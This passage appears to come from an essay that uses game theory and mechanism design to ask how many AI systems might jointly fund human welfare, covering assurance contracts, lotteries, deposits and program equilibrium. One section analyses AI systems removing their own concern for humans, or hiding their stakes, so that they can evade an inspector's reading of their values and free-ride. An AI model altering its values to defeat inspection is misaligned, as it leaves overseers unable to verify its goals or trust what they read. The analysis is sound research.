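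DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting each party disclose information on condition that the others have bound themselves to use it in an agreed way. They illustrate the problem with two countries in a dispute over territory. Suppose that country 2 would win a war with 80 percent probability if its army is strong and 40 percent if it is weak, and that each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. Country 1 thinks a strong army and a weak one are equally likely. Its best choice is to offer 30 percent of the territory, which a weak country 2 would accept. A strong country 2 expects fighting to be worth 70 percent of the territory after those losses, so it rejects the offer and they fight.

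Country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could then attack, so country 2 keeps them out. With conditional disclosure, it admits them only if country 1 has already committed to offering 80 percent to a strong opponent and leaving the weak point alone. Country 1 then gets 20 percent and country 2 gets 80, compared with the 10 and 70 percent they would expect from the war. An AI system may have a similar weak point. In an earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) note that a system whose network has no cleanly separated parts might be unable to reveal anything without exposing exploitable information.

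Their theorem covers any number of parties. Each submits a device that checks the others' devices. If all the devices match the agreed plan, the parties disclose their private information to one another and carry out the plan. If one party submits a different device, the others punish it and reveal nothing to it. Any feasible outcome can then be an equilibrium if each party expects at least as much as it could secure when the others do their worst to it. Earlier theorems about conditional promises also required that no party could gain by misreporting its private information. Verified disclosure removes that requirement, which caused the trouble with hidden stakes.

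In the running example, the worst the others can do to a system by withholding money is to leave human welfare unfunded, which gives that system 0. It can therefore be an equilibrium for every system to pay 5 and gain 15, for 250 systems to pay 20 each while the other 750 pay nothing, or for there to be no project. The theorem shows that an efficient agreement is possible but doesn't select one. It also assumes that the other systems would bind themselves to abandon the project if one refused.

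Several techniques might limit what a system has to reveal. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, might let parties release only the information that a bargain needs. A system could perhaps prove that its stake is at least 5 while hiding the exact number. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a sealed box in which copies of the systems read each other's full code and report only the agreed outputs. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. These techniques protect privacy, but they can't supply the missing measure of concern. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a test gave a certain result for certain weights, but the other systems would still have to trust the test.

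### A system that changes its own values

Forethought has a deeper objection, which applies even if inspection works perfectly. Suppose a designer can read every system's values and all the systems are perfectly rational. The designer offers a contract that takes effect only if every system that cares about humans agrees to contribute. One erratic refusal could ruin such a contract among humans, but the designer could predict exactly which systems would accept and make the offer only to them.

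A system that foresees this offer can gain by altering itself beforehand so that it no longer cares about humans. It will then predictably refuse to contribute, so the designer leaves it out of the deal, and the others fund the human welfare it used to care about. But every system that cares about humans has the same incentive. If they all alter themselves, none will be left to fund human welfare, and the deal won't happen.

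Inspection makes this manoeuvre more attractive because a system with a stake of 20 can no longer get away with claiming a stake of 0. It would have to actually change its stake to 0 to pass inspection.

### Would a system that cares about humans do this?

A familiar argument in AI safety suggests that a system that wants humans to do well should want to keep that goal. The system judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now, and a future self with different goals would usually do less to achieve the current ones. In the running example, the strength of this argument depends on whether the system is pivotal. The table shows how much each choice is worth under the values the system has before any change.

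| | Keeps its concern and pays 5 | Removes its concern |
|---|---|---|
| The others would fund human welfare without it | 15 | 20 |
| The project would collapse without it | 15 | 0 |

A pivotal system would lose 15 units by removing its concern for humans, so it keeps that concern. A system that isn't pivotal gains 5 units by removing its concern, because humans do just as well and another system provides the care. Its present concern doesn't prevent the removal, since that concern is satisfied either way.

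If the system is unsure which case it is in, it gains by removing its concern if it thinks the others are more than 75 percent likely to carry on. With the same bill of 5, the threshold would be about 17 percent for a stake of 6 and 95 percent for a stake of 100. The systems that care least would therefore be the first to change themselves.

The designer's rule largely determines whether a system is pivotal. Suppose the designer divides the 5,000 units equally among the systems that still care. After 500 systems have removed their concern, the others contribute 10 each. After 750 have done so, the remaining 250 contribute 20 each, the most the good is worth to them. Until then, no system ends the project by removing its own concern, so each does better by removing it. If they all act at once, they may destroy the project, as Forethought fears. If they act one at a time and can see one another,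 they might stop when around 250 systems still care. Those systems would fund human welfare but gain almost nothing from doing so.

The table leaves out what a system would do later, once it no longer cared about humans. It might harm them whenever this brought a small profit, which would be a loss by the system's present values. If the system estimated a 30 percent chance that its altered self would undo the whole project, it would expect to lose 6 units by those present values, more than the 5 it would save. This risk should matter most to powerful systems, whose later choices could affect humans greatly.

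But a system could avoid that danger by keeping its concern for humans and binding itself never to pay for their welfare. Its later self would still avoid harming humans, and the other systems would still have a reason to fund the project without it. An inspector would correctly find that the system had a stake of 20, but the promise would stop the fund from using that stake to get a contribution. Systems' wish to preserve their goals is therefore a good reason to doubt that they would erase their concern, but a much weaker reason to expect them to pay.

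### The race to commit first

Forethought considers a way to remove the incentive. The designer could commit in advance to include every system that has ever cared about humans, if it can verify the history of their values. In the running example, the contract would name all 1,000 systems and require each to sign. A system that had removed its concern would still receive the offer and refuse it, and the project would collapse. Judged by its original values, the system would lose 15 units by removing its concern, so it would have no reason to do so.

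This works only if the designer commits first. Suppose one system has already removed its concern for humans. If the designer insists on including that system, the project fails and the total gain is 0, but if the designer leaves it out, the other 999 still gain 14,980 in total. A designer who wants the project to succeed will leave it out, and a system that expects this will hurry to change itself before the designer commits. The designer has an equally strong reason to commit before the system changes. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, the contract includes a system that will refuse, and humans get nothing. Forethought suspects that this race may have no solution.

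Past values are also hard to verify. A system could destroy its old weights, or a parent system could build successors that had never cared about humans. The designer might presume that any system without a complete record once cared, and count successors as part of their parent's history. But a presumption can't make a system contribute, and the project would fail if the designer named a system that had never cared.

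Developers could help the designer by preserving weights and training records before AI systems can alter themselves. Someone would still have to read a stake from those records. The designer would also have to be unable to drop a system from the list later, even when doing so would save a gain of almost 15,000 units.

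## Getting enough systems to sign

Suppose inspection has worked, and everyone knows that each of the 1,000 systems has a stake of 20. Each system must still decide whether to take part. Nobody can charge a system that stays out of a voluntary agreement or stop it from benefiting from the result.

### Bargaining among those who turn up

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a truly voluntary agreement has two stages. Each party first decides on its own whether to attend, and then those who attend bargain efficiently, as in the Coase theorem. In the running example, the systems that attend will fund the project if their combined stakes cover its cost, which requires at least 250 systems.

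| Systems attending | Each pays | Each gains | Gain to one that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 500 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 251 | 19.92 | 0.08 | 20 |
| 250 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

As with systems that remove their own concern for humans, a system gains by leaving until only 250 remain. The funded outcome is stable only at that point, with the other 750 free-riding. This is efficient in the economist's sense, since the total gain is still 15,000 units, but the free-riders get all of it. Having nobody attend is also stable, since one system can't fund the project alone.

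Dixit and Olson find the same spread in their model, from extremely inefficient outcomes to fully efficient ones, and show that even very small transaction costs can eliminate the efficient outcome. In the running example, the 250 payers gain nothing, so any cost of attending would keep them away. If the project cost 4,990 units instead, they would gain 0.04 each, and an attendance cost of 0.05 would be enough to keep them away. Their remedy is a form of coercion. In *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, Hong and Lim (2016) had people play the game in a laboratory, and the outcome also fell short of full efficiency.

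Defenders of Coase reasonably reply that the game does have efficient equilibria, and that it is unclear why the players couldn't coordinate on one, as Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) report in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*. Human strangers might struggle to agree on which 250 of them should contribute. AI systems that can communicate effortlessly should find this much easier, although they would still need some way to choose the contributors.

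### Goods that come in any amount

A public good is harder to fund when spending on it can vary than when it is a fixed project. In *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, Saijo and Yamato (2009) ask whether each party would rather join a funding scheme than stay out when everyone else joins. In one of their examples, two parties have 3 and 4 units of wealth. Their utilities are x + 2 ln y and x + 3 ln y, where x is what a party keeps and y is total spending on the public good. Under Lindahl's personal prices, they contribute 2 and 3.

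| | Utility from joining | Utility from staying out while the other joins |
|---|---|---|
| Party with 3 units | 4.22 | 5.20 |
| Party with 4 units | 5.83 | 6.08 |

Each of the two systems prefers to stay out if the other joins. Saijo and Yamato prove that every scheme that produces Lindahl's division fails their test of voluntary participation for all utilities of this form and any number of parties. With 1,000 systems and utility x + 20 ln G, staying out has the same effect as falsely reporting no concern for humans, and a system that does so saves about a thousand times what it loses.

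The most general theorem covers any scheme in which a new member never causes the existing members to contribute more in total. Total spending then rises by at most what the new member pays. If that member values a unit of the good no more than a unit of its own wealth, it loses by joining. In a large group that already spends nearly the efficient amount, this is true of almost every member.

The theorem assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and it concerns goods that can be provided in any amount. For all-or-nothing goods, Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) note that efficient equilibria exist, and that no group of parties could gain by abandoning one together. Saijo and Yamato also describe an exception in which only the organiser can produce the good and it can cancel production unless everyone joins, which gives everyone a reason to join. But the organiser would need enough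 power to stop the parties from producing the good without it, and 999 systems that want humans to do well could help humans directly.

### Holdouts who want better terms

A free-rider hopes the deal will go ahead without it. Another kind of holdout refuses now in order to join later on better terms. In Ellingsen and Paltseva's example, two families on an island both want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the gain, each ends up 8 ahead.

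Suppose one family refuses to contribute. The other buys the poor cable alone for 25 and sells its neighbour access for 10, half of what access is worth. The family that refused ends up 10 ahead, 2 more than if it had contributed, and the buyer ends up 5 ahead. Together they gain 15 instead of 16 and have a worse cable. If both refuse, neither has electricity.

This holdout eventually pays because the buyer can keep it off the cable. AI systems can't stop one another from benefiting from human welfare, so one that refuses to sign never has to contribute. The others might still pay it to join if its contribution would improve the result.

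Ellingsen and Paltseva studied such a case in later work, and *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) extends it. Suppose four parties each have an amount M, and every unit contributed is worth 0.4 to each of them. If all four give everything, each ends up with 1.6M. If one stays away and the other three give everything, the absentee has 2.2M and the others have 1.2M each. The four could still gain another 0.6M in total if the absentee contributed too. If they split this gain equally, the absentee ends up with 2.35M and the others with 1.35M each, so the absentee benefits from its refusal both by free-riding and by bargaining from a stronger position.

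Okada nevertheless proves that if talks are unlikely to break down between rounds, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins immediately. The example suggests that this is because the other three can wait for the absentee instead of signing without it. If they expect it to join in the next round, they get 1.6M each by waiting but only 1.35M by signing first, which strengthens the absentee's position. Waiting is better unless the chance of a breakdown exceeds about 56 percent, so an absentee that expects them to wait gains nothing by staying away.

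This is good news for projects that can always use more money. But Okada's proof assumes that the efficient outcome requires a contribution from every party, which isn't true of a fixed project. Once 999 systems have covered the 5,000 units, adding the last one creates no further gain, so it can still benefit without contributing.

### Contracts that wait for enough signatures

An assurance contract takes effect only if enough parties sign it. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains its appeal with the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who works on the dike while the others stay at home loses 100 in wasted effort. One who works alongside everyone else gains 900, and one who stays at home while the others build it gains 950. Residents may therefore decide not to help, either because their work could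 be wasted or because the others could build the dike without them.

If the mayor promises to start only when enough workers have gathered, nobody's effort is wasted. This is enough for residents who would never knowingly free-ride but were afraid of working alone. Self-interested residents still prefer the 950 they get from free-riding to the 900 they get from working. The mayor can deal with them by starting only if everyone in town signs, because each resident then chooses between 900 and nothing.

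In the running example, a contract that requires all 1,000 signatures makes every system pivotal, so no system gains by refusing if the others sign. But a system that expects another to refuse has no reason to sign, so pessimism can be self-fulfilling. Rare mistakes can also make the contract fail. If each system independently fails to sign one time in a thousand, the contract succeeds only 37 percent of the time. If the failure rate is 1 percent, it succeeds about four times in 100,000.

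Unanimity also allows the other kind of holdout. The other 999 systems would gain 14,980 units in total even if the last one contributed nothing. If they can't proceed without its signature, it could demand nearly that much for signing. The organiser can refuse to negotiate, but it must then be willing to let the project fail over a demand that would still leave the other systems better off. A lower threshold removes this bargaining power because the others can proceed without the holdout, but it makes free-riding possible again.

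### Forethought's model of a 90 percent threshold

Forethought models the effect of a lower threshold in a group of 1,000 parties, each of which values a dollar spent on the shared good at 1 percent of a dollar spent on itself. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1 and $900 goes to the shared good, which is worth $9 to every party. Contributions above $900 are wasted. If fewer than 900 sign, nobody pays. All the parties decide at the same time, without knowing what the others will do.

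It is not an equilibrium for everyone to sign, because any one party could save its dollar by refusing. Forethought therefore looks for an equilibrium in which every party signs with the same probability p. Each must then be indifferent between signing and refusing, which requires

Pr(X = K − 1) × (V − S) = Pr(X ≥ K) × S

Here X is the number of other parties that sign, K is the threshold, V is what the funded good is worth to one party, and S is what a signer pays. The left side is the chance that the party's signature is decisive, times what it gains in that case. The right side is the chance that the others reach the threshold anyway, times the payment the party would waste by signing.

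With K = 900, V = 9 and S = 1, the solution is p ≈ 89.5 percent, and the contract succeeds about 33 percent of the time. The average party gains about $2.70, compared with $8 if it were one of exactly 900 signers.

The contract needs larger gains to succeed in larger groups. In a group of 100 million with the same threshold, the number of signers varies by about 3,000 in either direction, so one signature is very rarely decisive. If each party values the shared good at 0.1 percent of its private good, success is worth $90,000 to it and the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. If each values it at 0.001 percent, success is worth $900. Forethought puts the chance of success in this weaker case at 0.001 percent, but its equation gives about 0.11 percent, roughly a hundred times as much. Even at the higher figure, the contract fails about 999 times in 1,000, although each signer would pay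 $1 for a benefit of $900.

As a rough rule, when 90 percent of a group must sign, an even chance of reaching that threshold requires a net gain of about 12 times each signer's contribution in a group of 1,000, and about 3,800 times in a group of 100 million. The running example falls well short, because with a threshold of 900, each signer contributes 5.56 units and has a net gain of 14.44, only 2.6 times its contribution.

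The next table applies the equation to the running example for several thresholds. The last column assumes that a system intending to sign fails to do so one time in a thousand.

| Refusals the contract allows | Success if nobody makes mistakes | Success with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 1 | 96% | 74% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 48% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

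The systems use up the allowance by refusing on purpose when the contract allows many refusals, and although they never do so when it allows none, mistakes then cause most deals to fail. The best contract in this example allows two refusals, a much narrower margin than Forethought's 10 percent. The organiser would need a good estimate of how often the systems make mistakes.

### Choosing the signers by lottery

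Forethought's result depends on the parties deciding independently, but systems that can easily talk to each other don't have to. In Forethought's example, a public lottery could name 900 of the 1,000 parties as signers. If each named party expects the other 899 to sign, it gains 8 by signing and 0 by refusing. The other 100 parties gain 9 each and have no reason to interfere.

Tabarrok's analysis supports this. When a contract needs K signatures from a larger group, and the good is worth more to each signer than their share of the cost, any set of exactly K signers is an equilibrium. The lottery only has to pick one of these sets. Before the draw, each party's expected gain is 8.1, three times as much as when they all decide independently. A lottery is also the natural way to decide which systems should pay in Dixit and Olson's game.

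The lottery has to meet several conditions:

- No party can rig the draw, and all of them can see the result.
- The organiser knows which parties care about the good, so that it doesn't name one that will refuse whatever happens.
- The draw includes parties that never agreed to take part. If it included only volunteers, a party could gain 9 by not volunteering.
- The named parties believe that a refusal will end the project.

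A party could still stay off the list by modifying itself beforehand so that it no longer cares about the good. The lottery is also still fragile in the way unanimous contracts are, because all 900 named parties must sign. If each fails to sign by mistake one time in a thousand, a single draw succeeds only 41 percent of the time.

The organiser can draw a new list whenever one fails, but a party that refuses to sign then has a one in ten chance of being left off the next list. If the next list were certain to succeed, refusing would be worth 8.1 on average and signing only 8. With unlimited redraws, refusing could therefore be the better choice every time. The mistakes that make redraws necessary also make refusing risky, because they could cause every later list to fail. With up to eight redraws remaining, this risk outweighs the possible gain of 0.1, so the organiser can draw nine lists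 in all without giving anyone a reason to refuse.

Drawing each new list from all the parties works badly if one of them always refuses, because nine in ten lists will include it. The organiser could drop refusers from later lists, but a party that refuses on purpose would then free-ride on any later success and gain 9. Signing is still better than refusing if at most two redraws remain, so the organiser can use three lists in total.

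Another way to handle mistakes is to have reserves, extra parties that sign at the same time as the 900 named parties but contribute only if they have to replace one of them. With two reserves, the named parties still do better by signing, because mistakes are likely enough to use up both, but with three they would do better by refusing.

| Rule | Success with mistakes only | Success if one party also always refuses |
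|---|---|---|
| One list | 41% | 4% |
| Up to nine lists, refusers stay in the draw | 99% | 31% |
| Up to three lists, refusers drop out | 79% | 65% |
| One list with two reserves | 94% | 79% |

These figures depend on the assumed rate of mistakes, but they suggest that Forethought's model is too pessimistic about parties that can communicate. A little slack can make up for accidents without making refusal worthwhile. The limit on redraws is the weak point, because after the last list fails, another draw could still gain the group 8,100 in total, and nearly everyone would want one. If the parties expect the organiser to give in, the limit no longer deters refusal. So the organiser must be able to commit itself to stopping, perhaps through a program that the others can read.

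### Paying signers when the deal fails

Tabarrok proposes a different remedy for pessimism, the dominant assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur promises to pay each signer a bonus if too few others sign. In the running example, the contract might require all 1,000 signatures and offer a bonus of 1 unit. A system that refuses gains nothing, while one that signs gains 15 if all the others sign and 1 if any of them refuses. Signing is therefore better whatever the others do. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) makes the same point with a donor who pays $80 for a good worth $100 if the campaign succeeds and collects a bonus if it fails.

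The bonus removes the equilibrium in which nobody signs because nobody expects anyone else to. If everyone signs, the entrepreneur doesn't have to pay the bonus and can charge each signer almost the full value of the good. In the running example, a price of 19.99 units would leave the entrepreneur a profit of 14,990. Tabarrok expects competition among entrepreneurs to push the price down toward 5.

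Forethought objects that the main reason to free-ride is the hope that the others will succeed without you, and the bonus does nothing about that because it pays out only when they fail. Even with a bonus, a unanimous contract still collapses after one mistake. Forethought expects the bonus to make little difference with a 90 percent threshold, since anyone with enough money for large bonuses could spend it on the good instead.

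If the 1,000 parties in Forethought's example decide independently, a bonus of $0.10 raises the chance of success from 33 to about 42 percent, and a bonus of $1, as large as the contribution itself, raises it to about 67 percent. But the larger bonus would cost its sponsor nearly $300 on average, a third of the price of the good. The signers' payments all go to the good, so the bonus works well in this case only if someone outside the group is willing to lose money.

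Hidden stakes make matters worse. If each party's stake can lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, Tabarrok's paper suggests that the entrepreneur's profit grows in proportion to the number of parties. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that this is a mathematical error and that the profit grows only with the square root of that number, the same limit other voluntary schemes face when stakes are hidden. For 1,000 systems with stakes spread evenly between 0 and 40, its formula gives about 250 units, far below the 5,000 they need. The post suggests that artificial general intelligence might do better by predicting what agents want and using agents whose code is open.

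Experiments with people are more encouraging. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok reports that refund bonuses worked in laboratory tests he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, and says that they can fund some types of public goods privately. The tests show that the bonus can change people's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about a thousand AI systems, which may be better at spotting a chance to free-ride.

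### Matching funds and deposits

Quadratic funding encourages people to donate by matching what they give. Under the usual formula, donations of c₁ to cₙ produce total funding of

G = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

so a project with many small donors receives far more than one with a few large donors. In the case where each system has utility x + 20 ln G, the best donation for each of the 1,000 systems is 0.02 units. Total funding then reaches 20,000 units, which is exactly the efficient amount.

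But the systems themselves give only 20 units in total, the same as they would without coordination. The other 19,980 come from the matching fund. Forethought makes the general objection that quadratic funding needs an outside source of money, and that it is unclear what this would be without a government that collects taxes. If the systems had to fill the matching fund themselves, each would prefer to leave that to the others.

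Schemes with several rounds can collect money before anyone has to trust a promise. The economists Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed one in which every party first pays a deposit. If anyone fails to pay, the others get their deposits back and the scheme ends. If everyone pays, each party gets its deposit back once it has contributed its share. In the running example, a deposit of 6 units would be enough. A system that refused to contribute would save 5 units but lose its 6-unit deposit, so it would contribute even if it expected the others to make up the shortfall.

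The deposit solves the problem of collecting the money without courts or taxes, but each system must still decide whether to pay the deposit. Because the scheme requires a deposit from everyone, each system is pivotal, but one refusal or mistake ends the project. If the organiser goes ahead with 900 deposits instead, a system can save its money by leaving the others to pay.

The systems could also contribute in instalments, with each round going ahead only if everyone contributed to the previous one. This limits how much a system can lose if the others stop contributing. But suppose all 1,000 systems have contributed four instalments of 1 unit and one withholds the fifth. The others can complete the project by contributing about 0.001 units more each, whereas if they follow the rule and stop, they each lose a benefit worth 20 units. The threat to abandon the project over one missed instalment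 becomes less believable as the project nears completion.

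## Making promises binding with readable programs

The systems could make a threat to abandon the project believable by giving up the power to reconsider. Each system could hand its decision to a computer program that it can't change afterwards and that can read the other systems' programs before acting. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) worked out what such programs could achieve. The idea builds on the mathematician John von Neumann's point in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

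### Cooperating only with exact copies

Tennenholtz imagines two programmers who must each decide whether to open some disk space to public use. Each would rather both share than neither, but would do best by using the other's space and keeping their own closed. Bob and Sally face the same choice over the radio station. Each programmer could submit a program that always shares, one that always refuses, or one that shares if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise.

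If both submit it, the texts match and both cooperate. A programmer who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and can then do no better than mutual defection. Switching would reduce Bob's gain from 25 to 0. He originally held back because that was better for him whatever Sally did, but now what she does depends on which program he submits. Tennenholtz calls a set of programs a program equilibrium if nobody can gain by submitting a different one.

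In the running example, each system could submit the program "Pay 5 units if all 1,000 programs are identical to this one; otherwise pay nothing". If they all do, each gains 15 units. If one submits something else, the other 999 programs pay nothing, and the system that switched gets 0 unless it pays the whole 5,000 itself. The payoffs are the same as under a contract that requires every signature. But the programs need no organiser or court, and the 999 will stop the project even when their owners could together gain 14,980 units by carrying on.

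This program's weakness is that it compares texts, not behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that the program will defect against a version of itself that differs only by a comment, a note for human readers that has no effect when the program runs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, expect this to happen when different communities write their own versions. With 1,000 systems, one stray space in one program would leave humans with nothing, even though every system meant to contribute.

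The systems could agree on the exact text beforehand, which should be easy if they can talk freely. Relaxing the rule is riskier, because if the program required only 900 copies and divided the 5,000 units equally among the copies it found, a system could submit "never pay" and gain 20.

### Searching for a proof

A program could instead respond to what the others will do. If two programs each follow the rule "cooperate if the other cooperates", they could consistently both cooperate or both defect, so the rule doesn't settle the outcome. Some other rules have no consistent outcome. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. Each shop's price would then have to be $50 below the other's.

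In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano (of the kingdom example), Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) avoided this difficulty with programs that look for proofs about each other's code. The basic program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters. It goes through every possible text of that length in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a valid proof. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit this program, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too.

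It is less clear what the program does when it meets its own copy. It cooperates only if it first finds a proof that it cooperates, which sounds circular, and one might expect both copies to give up and defect. In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let P be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy". Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies it in roughly these steps:

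1. Suppose a proof of P exists. The program would find it and cooperate, which would make P true.
2. This reasoning uses only the program's code, so the formal system can carry it out. The system therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P.
4. Each copy finds that proof and cooperates.

Step 3 is surprising. Löb's argument uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove L and can also prove that L is provable, so it can prove P. By step 2, P is then true. So if L is provable, P is true, which is what L means. We have therefore proved L, and P follows. The formal system can carry out the same argument, so it also proves P.

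A real program can't search forever, but Critch and colleagues show that the copies still cooperate if the search limit, k, is large enough. The limit can also change what happens with another program they describe, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short, but with a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

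When the trusting program meets its own copy, both defect. Löb's theorem applies again, with defection in place of cooperation. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists. In the running example, if each of the 1,000 programs paid unless it could prove that another wouldn't, none would pay and humans would get nothing. Suspicious programs would do better. Suppose each pays 5 if it can prove that the other 999 will each pay 5. A proof that all 1,000 pay would lead every program to pay, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they all pay.

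In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled what happens when a suspicious program meets a trusting one. The suspicious program defects and the trusting one cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code produces the other, so the two must take opposite actions. Since nobody can exploit the suspicious program, it must be the one that defects.

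Unlike exact copies, the suspicious programs can differ in wording, length and even programming language. But they must be able to prove things about each other, and Cooper and colleagues note that this may be difficult or impossible for a large neural network. Proofs can be hard even for simple programs. Suppose a system's program contributes only because it searched for a reason to refuse and found none. To rely on that contribution, the others must prove that the search fails, and Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can be longer than any proof checked in the search. How much longer is an open problem in logic. A system could therefore be certain to contribute and still be unable to convince the others.

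### Running the other program

Programs can simulate one another instead of relying on proofs. Suppose Bob's program cooperates without checking Sally's program 5 percent of the time, and otherwise runs her program and copies what it does. If Sally submits the same program, her simulated program may simulate Bob's in turn, creating a chain. On average, the chain contains 19 simulations before one cooperates without checking, and every program above it then cooperates too. If Sally submitted a program that always defected, she would gain 100 only 5 percent of the time, for an average gain of 5, compared with 25 for cooperating.

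This works even when nobody understands the other program, since it only has to be run. But in larger groups, the number of simulations keeps growing. With three parties, each program has two others to simulate, and each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. With 1,000 systems, each simulation would start about 949 others, and the third round alone would contain more than 800 million. Simulating only one program, chosen at random, avoids this growth, but then the programs have no way to distinguish an unprovoked defection from one that punishes another program.

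Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below, say, 0.05, to determine how many earlier rounds to simulate. It runs all the programs for those rounds with shortened lists, so each behaves as if it were in an earlier round. A simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated. Each simulation has a shorter list than the program that started it, so the process ends.

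In the running example, the rule could be to contribute 5 units in the first round, and in any later round if everyone has contributed so far. The systems would simulate 19 rounds on average, which would take about 19,000 program runs if they saved their results. A system that never contributed would benefit from the others' contributions only when there were no earlier rounds to simulate, which happens 5 percent of the time. Even if the others then made up the shortfall, it would gain 1 unit on average instead of 15.

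Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this kind, if they share random numbers, can sustain any achievable outcome in which every party gets more than it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every such outcome in general, but it can when each party's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each party's action. The running example doesn't meet that condition, because 5 more units are worth nothing when the fund holds 3,000 but complete the funding when it holds 4,995. This leaves open whether simulation without shared random numbers could fund a fixed project.

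The systems could probably create shared random numbers themselves. Kalai and colleagues use a method in which two parties each choose a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, add them, and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either party chooses at random, the result is random whatever the other chose. The method also works when 1,000 systems each choose a number, so one honest system would be enough to stop the rest from rigging a draw.

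### Many possible agreements

Tennenholtz extends the copying program to any number of parties. Each party's program contains the same plan, which lists what everyone should do and how the others should punish anyone whose program differs. Any outcome the parties can reach by acting independently can then be an equilibrium, as long as each party gets at least what it could secure against the worst punishment. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar result about games the same players repeat many times.

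As with the conditional devices of DiGiovanni and Clifton, the worst punishment in the running example is that the project goes unfunded. Any plan in which no system contributes more than 20 units can therefore be an equilibrium, as long as it raises the required 5,000.

| Plan | Gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 pay 5 | 15 | none | 15,000 |
| 500 pay 10 and 500 pay nothing | 10 | 20 | 15,000 |
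| All 1,000 pay 19 and waste 14,000 units | 1 | none | 1,000 |
| Nobody pays | none | 0 | 0 |

The last plan needs no punishment, because if the other 999 programs never contribute, a system gains nothing by submitting one that would. The wasteful plan is stable because a system that objected to it would lose its 1 unit of gain, so the ability to punish refusal supports a bad plan as well as a good one.

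Shared lotteries make still more outcomes possible. Kalai and colleagues consider two firms that could enter a market. A firm earns 10 if it enters alone and 1 if both enter, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If they decide independently, with the same chance of entering, they can average at most about 2.8 each. If a shared coin toss decides which one enters, they average 5 each.

The folk theorem doesn't select among these outcomes, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own construction "requires substantial coordination" before it produces anything better than mutual punishment. AI systems that communicate freely could do some of this coordination by circulating one plan for everyone to copy. They should have little trouble rejecting the wasteful plan, since equal shares of 5 make every system better off. But each system would rather be one of the 500 that pay nothing than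 pay 5, and talking doesn't remove that conflict. Equal shares are an obvious compromise when stakes are equal, but several plans can look fair when stakes or wealth differ.

### Refusing before the others write their programs

In Dixit and Olson's game, a system can gain 20 by staying away. Their result and these are both correct because they assume different orders of events. In a program game, every party submits a program and none can bind itself beforehand. Staying out is therefore another program, and the others' code already contains the response to it. Dixit and Olson's parties bargain only after they have seen who is missing, so they have no reason to carry out a threat that would hurt them.

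| Order of events | What the other 999 do | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All programs arrive together | Pay nothing, because their code requires it | 0 |
| The others bind themselves first | Pay nothing, because their code requires it | 0 |
| The refuser binds itself first | Write new programs and fund the project | 20 |

Suppose one system publishes a program that never pays and proves that it can't replace that program. The other 999, which haven't written their programs yet, get nothing if they write "pay 5 if all 1,000 pay", but gain almost 15 each if they write "pay 5.005 if these 999 programs match". They will choose the second, and the first system gains 20. Reading its code doesn't help them, because they learn only that it will never pay.

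Commitment is voluntary in Kalai and colleagues' model, so a party can decline to use a commitment device and play the original game. In their example of a divorce, each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. A spouse who hires no lawyer therefore faces aggression, so hiring a flexible lawyer is the best choice whatever the other spouse does. But this assumes that the spouses choose at the same time, because a spouse who saw that the other had irrevocably hired nobody could still choose how to respond.

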